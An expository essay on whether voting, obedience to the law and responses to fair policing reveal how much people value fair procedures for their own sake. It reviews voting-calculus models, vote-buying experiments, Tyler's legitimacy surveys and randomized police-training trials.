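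The small improvement in Finnish workers' ratings still isn't a measure of v. Representatives said that avoiding layoffs was one of their main goals, and layoffs seem to have fallen. Workers who felt better about their jobs may have valued the representatives for helping them stay employed.

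## Inferring the value of taking part from voting

Hundreds of millions of people go to the polls, even though doing so takes more effort than answering an employer's survey and one vote almost never changes the result.

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, set out what a person gains by voting instead of staying at home:

R = pB − C + D

Here p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is how much better off she is if her side wins, and C is what she gives up to vote, mostly time. D is whatever she gets from voting regardless of the result.

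If p is 1 in 10 million and B is $10,000, then pB is $0.001. If the trip to the polling station costs her $5 worth of time, she will go only if D is at least $4.999. Her vote doesn't show how much larger D is. A neighbour with the same costs who stays at home may have a D of $4, so the two could feel almost the same about voting.

D looks like v(p), the non-instrumental value of a procedure, because neither depends on the outcome. But when researchers infer D from the fact that people vote, it can include almost anything else that leads them to vote, such as a mistaken belief about their chance of deciding the election. A woman who believes she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election thinks her vote is worth $10, so D isn't needed to explain why she votes. Looking back on the problem in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), a short retrospective, Ordeshook wrote that he and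 Riker had mainly wanted to show that voters respond to how close an election is. Once they added D, their theory faced the same charge of tautology as procedural utility.

Another problem is that D is the difference between voting and abstaining for someone who already has the vote, whereas v(p) is the difference between a procedure that includes her and one that leaves her out. A dutiful voter could have a large D and still be happier with no election to vote in, just as someone who turns up for jury service out of duty may be glad never to be summoned again. Someone who never votes, on the other hand, might be outraged to lose the right.

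### Voting for other people's sake

B may be much larger than $10,000. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argued that voters also care about what the result does for everyone else:

B = B(self) + α × N × B(social)

N is the number of people the election affects, and B(social) is the voter's estimate of the average benefit per person. The weight α is how much she values a dollar for someone else compared with a dollar for herself.

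In their example, each candidate is likely to get between 47% and 53% of the vote, so the margin could be anything from a 6-point loss to a 6-point win. If every margin in that 12-point range is equally likely, the chance of an exact tie among n voters is about 1/(0.12n). With a million voters that is 1 in 120,000, so a vote is worth about eight cents to someone who would personally gain $10,000 if her candidate won. But if the million voters belong to a population of three million, and the better candidate would bring each person $10, one vote brings the population an expected $30 million ÷ 120,000, or $250. A voter with an α of 0.1 would spend up to $25 of her own money to cast that vote.

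The size of the electorate cancels out of the calculation. In a country ten times as large, her vote is a tenth as likely to decide the election, but ten times as many people benefit if it does.

Someone who votes for this reason may not value taking part at all. She would be just as pleased if other people's votes had produced the same winner without her.

The argument works only if voters are fairly generous, since an α of 0.1 means a voter would give up a dollar whenever doing so brings other people more than ten. It is also sensitive to p. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, cite an estimate that the average voter in the 2008 American presidential election had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. At those odds, in a country of 300 million, a benefit of $10 a head would make her vote worth $50 to the country and only $5 to her. But many voters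 think far more than $10 a head is at stake.

Edlin and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish voting for the social benefit from voting out of duty. The expected social benefit of a vote is proportional to p, the chance that it decides the election, so this motive should bring more people out in close elections. A duty to vote doesn't depend on how close the election is. Turnout does tend to be higher in close elections, but parties and the media also pay more attention to them, and Edlin and colleagues accept that other theories could explain turnout just as well. Their simulations also leave some room for D, the value of voting itself. In the two extreme cases they modelled, about 7% and 31% of eligible voters would turn out even if nothing were at stake.

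France provides a sharper test, because people in some overseas territories have voted after exit polls from the mainland came out. Tyran and Wagner describe a study by Rebecca Morton and others that estimated this news reduced turnout there by about 11%. So influence seems to matter to some people, but most of those who would have voted did so even when the election was effectively over. They may have voted out of duty or loyalty, or because their neighbours would notice if they didn't. Some may not have heard the news.

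### Voting because others will ask

Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested how much people care what their neighbours think. Before an American primary election, they sent some people a letter showing the recipient's own voting record and those of the neighbours. *Voting to Tell Others* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2016) reports that the letter raised turnout by 8 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for the average get-out-the-vote letter. The primary was not competitive, and get-out-the-vote campaigns have larger effects in uncompetitive elections. Still, the result suggests that some people who don't otherwise care enough to vote will do so if their neighbours might find out that they didn't.

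DellaVigna and colleagues estimated the dollar value of a milder pressure, which people feel when they expect friends or relatives to ask whether they voted. In 2011, the researchers visited households in the Chicago suburbs to conduct a short survey, already knowing from official records who had voted in the 2010 congressional election. The day before the visit, some households received a flyer that mentioned only a survey, and others received one that said the survey would be about voting. Non-voters were 20% less likely to take part in the survey if the flyer mentioned voting. Voters were no more likely to take part, which suggests they weren't very eager to tell anyone they had voted.

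The interviewers also offered some people $5 or a survey eight minutes shorter if they said they had not voted. The offer cut the share of non-voters who lied by 12 percentage points but had little effect on voters' answers.

The researchers used these responses, and the effect of offering $10 for the survey, to estimate what people would gain or lose each time someone asked whether they had voted. Looking like a voter instead of a non-voter was worth about $7 to a person, and the discomfort of lying was as bad as losing about $7. People reported that others had asked them about five times. Expecting these questions added about $15 to the value of voting, which is three times the cost of the trip in the earlier example. Yet the researchers predict that turnout would fall by only 2 percentage points, from 60%, if nobody ever asked, presumably because most voters have other reasons to vote.

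The $15 comes from shame about not voting. On average, people would have preferred not to be asked, even when they could truthfully say they had voted. This part of D therefore motivates people to vote without making them glad to have the chance. Pride in having voted may matter more when people's side wins. Democrats, who were the majority in these neighbourhoods, did badly in the 2010 elections, and people registered for the Republican primaries were more willing to take the survey when they knew what it was about.

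Postal voting saves people the trip to the polling station, but it also lets them abstain without anyone noticing. Patricia Funk studied its introduction in Switzerland and found that average turnout changed little, and that the effect was more negative in small communities, where neighbours are more likely to know who turned up. If postal voting had only made voting easier, turnout should have risen everywhere.

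### Expressing a view when it costs almost nothing

People may also vote to express a loyalty or a conviction, much as fans cheer for a team without expecting to change the score. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky argued in 1993 that voters weigh this satisfaction against what they might lose by voting that way. The wish to express themselves should therefore influence people more when their votes are less likely to change the result.

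In a thought experiment by the economist Gordon Tullock, a woman who would never give $100 to a charity might vote for a tax that takes $100 from everyone and gives it to that charity. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the vote, supporting the tax costs her an expected ten cents. The tax could pass even if nobody who voted for it would have donated on their own.

The laboratory evidence for this low-cost theory is mixed. *An Experimental Study of Expressive Voting* (Carter and Guerette, 1992) had participants choose between cash for themselves and a donation to charity, varied the chance that the choice would count, and found only weak support for the theory. In *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), Tyran had 220 participants vote on whether to donate the $10 or so he had given each of them, and asked how many others they expected to approve. The theory predicts that people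 who are sure their own vote won't matter will be the most likely to approve the donation. Instead, people were more likely to approve the more approval they expected from others, as if they wanted to be on the winning side.

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni did find the predicted pattern in 2009, with 104 participants. Voters chose between an option that paid them more and a fairer one that paid the group more in total. The experimenters picked one voter at random and applied that person's choice to everyone, so each voter knew her chance of deciding the outcome, which ranged from 9% to 100%. Among people who voted, a larger share chose the fairer option when that chance was lower, although the share stayed below half.

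This method makes the odds clear, but it is less like an election because one person is fully responsible for the result. People may also take less care over a choice that probably won't count, and a careless vote for the fair option looks the same as an expressive one. Moses Shayo and Alon Harel designed an experiment with 360 participants to detect such carelessness. Participants could vote for an equal division of $50, an unequal division, or a third option that paid the decisive voter no more and left others in the group with less. Since the third option helps nobody, votes for it roughly indicate how often people choose without thinking.

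Even if the low-cost theory is right, we can infer little from it about how much expression is worth. The woman votes for the tax at an expected cost of ten cents but won't donate $100 on her own, so we know only that feeling generous is worth between ten cents and $100 to her.

### Buying people out of an election

Researchers can ask people to name a price for their vote instead of inferring D from turnout. In *Do People Care about Democracy?*, Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997) offered to buy participants' right to vote in the German federal election of 16 October 1994, using a mechanism that rewarded participants for naming their true price. A selfish person who knew how little one vote matters, and got nothing else from voting, should have been willing to sell for almost nothing.

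Tontrup and Morton (2015), in *The Value of the Right to Vote*, studied the value people place on the right to vote separately from the act of voting. During a real election, they offered people money either to give up the right or just to abstain. People were more willing to take money for abstaining than for giving up the right, although either deal would remove only one vote. Significantly more people refused to sell the right than later voted, so some turned down money for a right they didn't use. This fits the Swiss finding that having political rights matters more to life satisfaction than using them.

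Some of those who refused may have meant to vote and then had a busy day. Others may think it wrong to sell a vote, whatever it is worth to them. An altruistic voter of the kind Edlin and colleagues describe might also want up to $25 for her vote because of the good it could do. But she should want as much for abstaining as for giving up the right to vote, so altruism doesn't explain why people were more willing to abstain for money than to sell the right.

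Selling prices may also reflect a dislike of losing things. Saito (2021) asked Americans about the 2020 presidential election and Japanese citizens about an imaginary election for prime minister. People wanted 5 to 27 times as much to give up a ballot as they would pay to get one, compared with about 1.5 to 2.5 times for ordinary goods. They wanted more to accept a 10% dilution of their voting rights than they would pay for full rights. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that someone who would pay $10 for a vote might refuse to sell it for $100. The selling price may better measure the harm of taking a vote away, while the buying price may better measure the benefit of granting one.

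People may also pay for a vote because they overestimate its influence. In *Why votes have value* (2014), Dittmann, Kübler and colleagues had participants bid to take part in a vote where nobody's interests conflicted, and they bid substantial sums even though a vote should have been worth nothing. In a 2007 version of the paper, Dittmann and colleagues concluded that people enjoy being part of a group that exercises power, and noted that the premium disappeared when the vote had no material consequences for them. In 2014 the researchers concluded instead that people paid for instrumental reasons. Participants were too confident in their own judgment and expected too many mistakes from others, so they overestimated how much the group needed their vote.

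Turnout is therefore reasonable evidence that many people get something from the act of voting, or avoid embarrassment by it, unless they are altruistic enough for pB to be worth the trip. It is poor evidence of whether people value the right to vote, because it counts someone who votes only because the neighbours might ask as caring about having a say, and misses someone who would refuse to sell their vote but stays at home.

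## Comparing legitimacy and fear of punishment as reasons to obey the law

Suppose a woman loses in court, gets nothing she wanted from the decision, and is unlikely to be caught if she ignores the order. She obeys anyway, but would have been less willing to if the judge had refused to hear her. Neither the result nor the threat of punishment explains this effect of the hearing. This is why researchers have used obedience, like voting, as evidence that people care about procedures.

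The same evidence is of practical use to authorities, because enforcing the law through threats takes a lot of resources. Tyler (2009), in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, cited an estimate from observations of police at work that people fail to comply with officers about 22% of the time. Those who do comply often go back to what they were doing once the officers leave.

### From fair treatment to obedience

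In his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler, who also helped to develop the relational model, proposed a chain of causes:

fair treatment → legitimacy → compliance

When the police and courts treat people fairly, people come to see them as legitimate, meaning entitled to be obeyed. People then feel they ought to obey the law, even if they dislike what it asks and don't expect punishment.

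The rival explanation is deterrence. In its simplest form, a person breaks the law if

g > q × s

where g is what she gains by it, q is the chance of punishment, and s is what the punishment would cost her. A driver who would save £5 worth of time by speeding, and has a 1% chance of a £100 fine, faces an expected cost of £1, so according to this model she speeds. If she keeps to the limit, something else must be worth at least £4 to her. As with D in the theory of voting, that could be almost anything, including a fear of accidents. Tyler therefore had to ask people about their reasons as well as their behaviour.

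### The Chicago study

In the spring of 1984, Tyler surveyed a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone, and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, for example by speeding, littering, parking illegally, driving drunk or shoplifting. He also asked whether they thought these acts were wrong, whether other people would disapprove, how likely they thought punishment was, and whether they felt they ought to obey the law.

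Tyler (2016), in *Understanding the Force of Law*, reported the results alongside those of a national survey from 2012.

| Reason to obey | Chicago, 1984 | United States, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is morally wrong | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Felt obligation to obey the law | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Other people would disapprove | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Risk of punishment | 0.02 | 0.00 |

These are standardized regression coefficients. Among people in Chicago who gave the same answers about the other three reasons, a sense of obligation one standard deviation stronger went with reported compliance 0.11 standard deviations higher on average. Only morality and obligation had clear effects of their own.

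Conscience therefore predicted obedience far better than fear did, but it isn't part of Tyler's chain. Tyler points out that people's moral values come from outside the law and sometimes conflict with it. The evidence for the chain is the coefficient of 0.11 on obligation, which means that obligation on its own accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in compliance. Tyler still focuses on legitimacy because authorities can influence it more than they can influence morals, and because legitimacy can support a law regardless of its content.

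The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer objected that someone who doesn't steal because she thinks stealing is wrong isn't acting because of the law. He suggested looking at laws with no moral force. Tyler had no such law to study, but he divided the offences in the 2012 survey into two groups. For insurance fraud, shoplifting and buying stolen goods, which at least 92% of people thought wrong, the average correlation with compliance was 0.14 for legitimacy and 0.07 for perceived risk. For speeding and littering, it was 0.16 for both. (These figures ignore the minus signs on the risk correlations, which probably come from how the survey scored the answers.)

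Tyler emphasizes that legitimacy mattered about equally in both groups. But where people had less moral reason to obey, fear of punishment predicted obedience as well as legitimacy did. The comparison is rough, since 91% of people thought littering was wrong too.

The second round of interviews in Chicago let Tyler examine whether dealings with the police or courts changed people's views. That analysis relied on just 291 people who had a stake in recent dealings of this kind. The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, considered the repeated interviews the study's great strength, because researchers can't ethically arrange for the police to treat people badly. She also warned that other causal models might fit the data equally well, and that these results most needed replication.

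### New York and the pooled estimates

Sunshine and Tyler (2003), in *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support for Policing*, surveyed two samples of New Yorkers to find out what made them see the police as legitimate. They compared fair procedures with how likely the police were to catch offenders, how well they controlled crime and how fairly they distributed their services among groups. They concluded that procedures mattered most. Tyler's argument depends on this result, because if people saw the police as legitimate on account of low crime, obeying them for their legitimacy would still be a response to outcomes.

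The link between legitimacy and compliance was weaker. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) lists the correlation as 0.22 in one New York sample and 0.16 in the other. This meta-analysis pooled 95 samples from 64 studies to estimate the links from fair treatment to legitimacy and from legitimacy to compliance, along with any direct effect of fair treatment on compliance. Walters and Bolger repeated the analysis on the 12 longitudinal samples, which followed people over time.

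| Link | All samples | Longitudinal samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment to legitimacy | 0.455 | 0.323 |
| Legitimacy to compliance | 0.115 | 0.215 |
| Fair treatment directly to compliance | 0.053 | −0.007 |

The longitudinal results fit Tyler's theory well, since fair treatment had no detectable effect except through legitimacy. But that effect is small. Multiplying the first two links gives 0.05 for all samples and 0.07 for the longitudinal ones. So even if both links are causal, a person who came to see the police as one standard deviation fairer would become only 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations more law-abiding.

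The correlations behind these averages also vary a lot. About half the samples used to relate legitimacy to compliance come from one European survey, in which the correlation ranged from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain.

### What the answers may be measuring

In most of these studies, the same person reports both her attitudes and her offences, which may bias the comparison in favour of legitimacy. Someone who wants to impress the interviewer can exaggerate both her respect for the law and her obedience to it, making the two look more closely connected than they are. This affects the results for perceived risk less, because saying that she expects to be caught would not make her look especially respectable.

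Causation may also run in the opposite direction. People who obey the law have fewer unpleasant encounters with the police, so they have less reason to think the police are unfair. Sunshine and Tyler accepted that their surveys couldn't rule this out and called for experiments. Following people over time helps, but not if the same long-standing attitude affects both what they think of the police and what they do later.

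Walters had found signs of such an attitude in an earlier study of young men with long histories of delinquency. Their belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in its legitimacy at 19, which is the reverse of Tyler's first link. Walters suspected that questions about legitimacy might simply measure the opposite of hostility to authority, an attitude that changes slowly.

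Researchers also disagree about what counts as legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, define it as a sense of obligation to obey together with trust and confidence in the authorities. But in the relational model, trustworthiness is part of what makes treatment fair. If survey respondents rate how fair the police are and how much they trust the police, their two answers will agree partly because the questions overlap. This overlap may explain some of the strong link between fair treatment and legitimacy.

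Asking only about obligation avoids the overlap but creates another problem. The criminologists Anthony Bottoms and Justice Tankebe argue that people may say they should obey the police because they feel powerless to do anything else. A resident of a heavily policed district who agrees that "you should do what the police tell you" might mean that the police have a right to her obedience, or that she would be foolish to argue. If she means the second, researchers will count her fear as legitimacy, and comparing the two will not be very informative.

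Fair policing may also fail to increase compliance through legitimacy in places where people have good reason to be wary of the police. In a Nigerian survey of 600 adults that Walters and Bolger included, people who thought the police were fairer were more willing to comply, with a correlation of 0.40. But legitimacy had a correlation of only 0.07 with both perceived fairness and willingness to comply, so it can hardly explain the link between them.

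### The dispute over causation

Reducing crime through police training requires an even longer chain of effects than the one in the surveys. Training must change how officers behave, and the public must notice, before legitimacy and compliance can rise. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) repeated their 2017 conclusion that research had not shown this whole chain to be causal. They found encouraging evidence that training affects officers' attitudes and that some kinds of community policing improve people's views of the police, but not that these changes lead people to obey the law.

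Nagin and Telep are doubtful mainly because people form their views of the police over a lifetime, under the influence of family, neighbourhood and history. One polite traffic stop may not change those views much. If it raised a driver's opinion of police fairness by a tenth of a standard deviation, the longitudinal estimates imply that her compliance with the law would improve by 0.007 standard deviations. They are especially doubtful about crimes such as robbery, because the laws against those crimes have enduring legitimacy in any case.

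According to a summary in *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017), Tyler replied in 2017 that experiments and other causal studies from different fields were enough to justify going ahead with reform. He has also pointed out that an experiment can show that something affects behaviour in an artificial setting without showing how much it matters in ordinary life. Nagin and Telep answer that they object to more than the lack of a randomized experiment.

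Nagin and Telep have the stronger argument about crime. Experiments in other settings may show that people accept a decision more readily from someone who treats them well. But to reduce crime, an encounter with a police officer has to change whether someone obeys laws months later, and those laws may have had nothing to do with the encounter. Tyler has a stronger case for the narrower claim that people treated well are more willing to accept an immediate decision.

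### Why fear of punishment may matter more than surveys suggest

Enforcement may still deter people from breaking the law, even though the coefficients on perceived risk are tiny. Surveys like Tyler's compare people who live under much the same police and courts. Suppose everyone in a city believes that the police catch 30% of drunk drivers. Perceived risk then can't explain why some residents drive drunk and others don't, but many more might drive drunk if the patrols stopped.

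Threats also matter only to people who are tempted to break the law. Tyler cites research showing that threats have little effect on people with strong moral objections to an offence, and most adults in a random sample probably have no wish to shoplift. A threat could deter most of the few who do and still have almost no effect on the average for the whole sample. Tyler notes that few people light a joint in front of a police officer, and he accepts that coercion works better when the authorities put enough resources into surveillance.

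In the simple model of deterrence, the certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable. A 2% chance of a £100 fine and a 1% chance of a £200 fine both have an expected cost of £2. In practice, certainty seems to matter more. Tyler says research consistently finds this, though he also thinks deterrence has small effects overall.

The older survey evidence on the severity of punishment was thin. Paternoster and Iovanni counted only three published studies in which people who thought punishments were harsher reported significantly less offending. The strongest correlation was −0.27, in a study by Grasmick and Bryjak, and severity mattered much more to people who thought punishment was likely. This makes sense if people multiply severity by likelihood, because even a terrible punishment would then deter little when the chance of it is close to zero.

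If Tyler and Mentovich are right that threats can weaken people's own commitment to the rules, more enforcement, such as stopping more drivers, could deter speeding but also make people less willing to obey when no officer is around. A survey that treats fear and legitimacy as separate influences would not detect this effect.

### What obedience says about welfare

Even if researchers proved every link in Tyler's chain, we still wouldn't know how much fair treatment benefits the people who receive it. Suppose a taxpayer declares more of her income and pays an extra £200 because the tax office was polite to her. She had already received the polite treatment and would still have had it if she had cheated, so the £200 doesn't measure v, the non-instrumental value of the procedure, which might be £5 or £500. In the experiments on decision rights, by contrast, people gave up money to keep control,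 so the amount they gave up measured how much they valued it.

She may gain in other ways, for instance if other people also pay their taxes and public services improve, but those gains come from the outcome. Nagin and Telep believe that fair treatment by the police has social value regardless of its effect on crime, but they acknowledge that research has not yet demonstrated the benefits.

Obedience can also do harm. Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton argued in 1989 that when people regard an order as legitimate, they may stop judging for themselves whether it is right. They asked a national sample of Americans about the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians. Tyler reports that 51% said they would follow orders to shoot civilians in the same situation.

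Even without such orders, legitimacy can keep people obedient while their lives get worse. Tyler's theory implies that authorities who follow fair procedures can keep public support through hard times. Hamilton doubted that this support would last once people ran short of food. While it lasted, a researcher who judged people's welfare by their obedience would not notice that they were going hungry.

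## Randomized trials of fair treatment by police and courts

Randomized trials are better suited than surveys to showing whether fair policing makes people respect the law, because chance decides who gets the fairer treatment. Some trials randomize how officers conduct one kind of encounter, and others randomize which officers receive training. Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) randomized training among 1,854 officers in Mexico City in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*.

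Few of these trials randomize the decision itself. A trial may ask an officer to explain a stop politely, but she still chooses whom to stop, search or arrest. *The limits of procedural justice* objects that procedural justice theory doesn't address when the police should use coercion at all. That is a serious gap in a theory of good policing, but it matters less for estimating v, the non-instrumental value of a procedure. The problem for that estimate is that officers who learn to treat people differently may also start to make different decisions.

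### Breath tests in Queensland

Roadside breath tests largely avoid this problem. Almost every driver passes, and nothing a driver says can change the reading. If drivers prefer a politer test, it can hardly be because they expect a better result.

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports a trial at 60 police roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned each roadblock to carry out either ordinary breath tests, which took about 20 seconds, or scripted ones. In the scripted tests, officers told drivers the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for suggestions about policing and thanked them. The script combined neutrality, trustworthy motives, voice and respect, so the trial can't show the effect of voice alone.

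Officers handed out 21,000 questionnaires, and drivers returned 13.2% of them. Drivers who had heard the script thought the stop was fairer and were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with the police. This is a small effect. The average driver in the scripted group was more satisfied than about 57% of the other group. Drivers who heard the script also reported slightly more compliance, by 0.07 standard deviations, but compliance here meant doing what the officer told them during the stop, not obeying the law afterwards.

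About 18% of drivers in the scripted group said the stop had changed their views on drinking and driving, compared with 15% of the others. The question didn't ask which way their views had changed, according to *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a review in CrimeSolutions, an American government register of crime programmes. The officers also talked about road deaths, according to a summary of Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues' *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, and that information, rather than fair treatment, could have changed some minds.

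Drivers annoyed by the longer stop may have thrown the questionnaire away. In the final sample, the response rate was 12.2% in the scripted group and 13.7% in the other, so the scripted group would have needed about 140 more replies to match. To cancel the effect on satisfaction, the 140 missing drivers would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations less satisfied than the average driver in the other group, which seems unlikely. A gap of half a standard deviation would cancel the effect on compliance.

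This calculation covers only the gap between the groups, and more than 86% of drivers in each group didn't reply. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) cites a later analysis suggesting that the results could withstand moderate nonresponse bias.

The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that v is positive even for people who get a good result. It doesn't show how large v is, since a driver can be more pleased with the officer and still have preferred a 20-second stop. If procedures matter more to people who get a bad result, the trial may underestimate what fair treatment is worth to a driver who fails the test.

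### The Scottish replication

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the Queensland result during a Scottish road safety campaign in the winter of 2013–14. Scottish police can't breathalyse drivers at random, so the stops were more varied than in Queensland. Officers checked lights and tyres, and asked for a breath test only if they suspected drinking. They also already talked to drivers a good deal, whereas Queensland officers had said almost nothing in ordinary stops.

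The researchers matched 20 road policing units into ten pairs and randomly chose one unit from each pair to add a set of messages about fairness and hand out a leaflet. All 20 units gave drivers questionnaires before and after this change. Drivers returned 816 of the 12,431 questionnaires, or 6.6%.

Ratings of fair treatment rose by 0.14 points in the ordinary units and fell by 0.04 in the experimental ones, a relative fall of about 0.19 (standard error 0.11). Satisfaction fell by 0.21 relative to the ordinary units, with the same standard error. Both results are significant only at the 10% level. The experiment had no clear effect on general trust in the police or on their legitimacy, although those estimates were also negative.

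Most of the gap in fairness ratings comes from an improvement in the ordinary units, and two of those units supplied 39% of all replies. A few unusually friendly officers there could have noticeably raised the ratings. The statistical model allowed for differences between the matched pairs but apparently not between the two units in a pair, so the true uncertainty may be larger than reported. Ratings also had little room to rise, since 87% of drivers described the police as completely respectful. The trial is better evidence that the messages failed to help than that they did harm.

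Even that conclusion assumes that drivers heard the messages. MacQueen and Bradford (2016) interviewed 55 officers from the experimental units for *Where did it all go wrong?* and found that many drivers probably had not. The researchers had wanted officers to work the messages into ordinary conversation, but supervisors in nine of the ten units told officers to read from a card. In the tenth, nobody remembered the card. Some officers refused to use it, while others tried it and soon gave up.

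Some officers took the script as a sign that their managers thought they were doing the job badly. Most had received an order with little explanation, which is roughly what procedural justice theory advises against. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that resentment may have affected how these officers treated drivers. That would explain a negative result better than if they had simply neglected the script. This is plausible, but the interviews took place about a year or more after the trial, and the officers discussed its disappointing results with the researchers. Some also resented the questionnaires, but the ordinary units had to hand those out too, so this can't explain the difference.

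### Training officers for high-crime streets

Changing how officers behave may take more than a card. Owens et al., in *Can You Build a Better Cop?*, observed that only expensive, intensive programmes had shown any sign of changing officers' behaviour in the field. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested such a programme in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly chose 14 officers for five days of training in procedural justice and gave 14 similar officers half a day on tactics and data collection. They then randomly divided 120 high-crime streets between the two groups for nine months.

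Observers rode with the officers and scored 508 interactions with the public, without knowing which officers had taken the longer course. The researchers also interviewed residents before and after the trial. About a third of the sampled households responded, but only 17% did in Houston after the trial, when the pandemic forced the researchers to interview by telephone.

| Measure | Trained group compared with the other |
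|---|---|
| Fair treatment, as scored by observers | 0.39 SD higher |
| Disrespect, as scored by observers | 0.51 SD lower |
| Arrests by the officers in the trial | More than 60% fewer |
| Residents' rating of police fairness | 0.10 SD higher, not significant |
| Legitimacy of the police on the street | 0.11 SD lower, not significant |
| Belief that the police harass people | 0.47 SD lower |
| Belief that the police use too much force | 0.34 SD lower |
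| Recorded crime incidents | 14% fewer |
| Calls from the public about crime | 9% fewer, not significant |

(SD stands for standard deviation. For residents' opinions, it measures how much the change in average opinion varied from street to street.)

The training clearly changed how officers behaved, but residents' opinions are harder to interpret. On a four-point scale, the belief that the police harass people fell by 0.06 on the trained officers' streets and rose by 0.08 on the others. The result for force is less certain than it looks because it comes from a one-tailed test, which considers only effects in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

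Residents didn't notice fairer policing, perhaps because many never met the trained officers, who provided only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets. The Queensland researchers, by contrast, surveyed people who had just dealt with an officer. Direct contact seems to matter. Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, in *A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy*, found that brief, friendly visits to people's homes, with no enforcement purpose, substantially improved attitudes towards the police.

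The trial is a poor test of v because officers became more polite and also made fewer arrests, and residents may have seen less harassment for either reason. Owens et al. also found fewer arrests in a Seattle experiment in which supervisors talked with officers about recent incidents and treated them as fairly as the officers were meant to treat the public. A study in Police Chief Magazine's *Police Legitimacy, Procedural Justice, and the Exercise of Police Authority* casts doubt on the idea that officers can create legitimacy simply by acting fairly in everyday encounters.

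The drop in arrests also makes the crime result harder to interpret. Monthly recorded incidents fell by about 6% on the trained officers' streets and rose by about 11% on the others. But the police write these records, and an officer who makes an arrest usually records an incident. By making fewer arrests, trained officers could have reduced recorded crime without reducing actual crime. Calls from the public don't depend on arrests in this way. They fell by less, and the fall was not statistically significant. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the effect on recorded crime was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests anyway. This supports their case, although the differences between cities were not statistically significant.

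Even if crime did fall, legitimacy can't easily explain it, because legitimacy didn't rise. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their results don't support the theory that fair treatment reduces crime by making the police more legitimate. They suggest that the untrained officers who still answered emergency calls on the same streets may have hidden an effect.

### The correction in Chicago

A city that wants to train its whole police force can still test the training with a staggered rollout, in which groups of officers train on different dates. Researchers compare officers who have trained with those still waiting. If the order is effectively random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. The comparison ends once everyone has trained, so this design detects early effects better than lasting ones.

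*Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers* (Wood, Tyler and Papachristos, 2020) used such a rollout to study 8,480 officers in Chicago. It estimated that the short training course reduced complaints by 10% and the use of force by 6.4% over two years.

The estimates were too large because the analysis had not properly accounted for differences in group size. Suppose a group of 50 officers receives ten complaints a month and a group of ten receives two. Complaints then fall by a tenth across the city for reasons unrelated to training, so the large group receives one fewer and the small group 0.2 fewer. If only the large group has trained, a comparison of the totals seems to show that training prevented 0.8 complaints a month. In fact, training had no effect, and complaints per officer fell from 0.20 to 0.18 a month in both groups.

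Wood, Tyler and Papachristos corrected the problem themselves, with the economists Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna, in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force and complaints against officers"*. They withdrew the 10% figure. The new analysis found no statistically significant reduction in complaints, and only suggestive evidence that officers used less force. Most estimates still pointed towards a benefit, but their ranges were wide enough to include almost no effect.

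### Conferences instead of court

Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and colleagues made a bigger change to the procedure in a set of experiments that began in Canberra in 1995. They randomly assigned offenders who had admitted their offenses to court or to a restorative justice conference. A police officer led each conference, where the offender, the victim if there was one, and their supporters discussed the harm and how to repair it. Separate experiments covered drink-driving, violence by young people, and property crime and shoplifting by juveniles. The drink-driving experiment was the largest, with 900 offenders.

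Offenders generally thought the conferences fairer than court. A theory based on voice would predict this, because offenders could say much more at a conference than in a brief court appearance. But in Sherman and Strang's early results, offending fell substantially only among the young people sent to conferences for violence. It did not fall substantially among the juvenile property offenders, and it rose slightly among the drink-drivers.

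A court could take away a driver's licence and a conference couldn't, which could explain the drink-driving result with little reference to fairness. This difference also makes the fairness ratings hard to use as evidence about v, because a driver who keeps her licence has a good reason to like the procedure that let her keep it. The experiment randomized the penalty as well as the hearing, so isolating the effect of the hearing would require magistrates and conferences to impose the same penalties.

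Tyler, Sherman and others later analyzed the drink-driving experiment and found that offenders who felt fairly treated had more respect for the law and were less likely to reoffend. This finding is no stronger than survey evidence, because the experiment randomly assigned who went to a conference, not who felt fairly treated.

An experiment in Baltimore has a similar limitation. Denise Gottfredson and colleagues compared offenders randomly assigned to a drug treatment court, where they regularly appeared before a judge, with offenders handled as usual. Their analysis suggested that these hearings reduced drug use partly because participants saw the process as fair. But the programme also included treatment, drug tests and penalties for failing them, which could have helped too.

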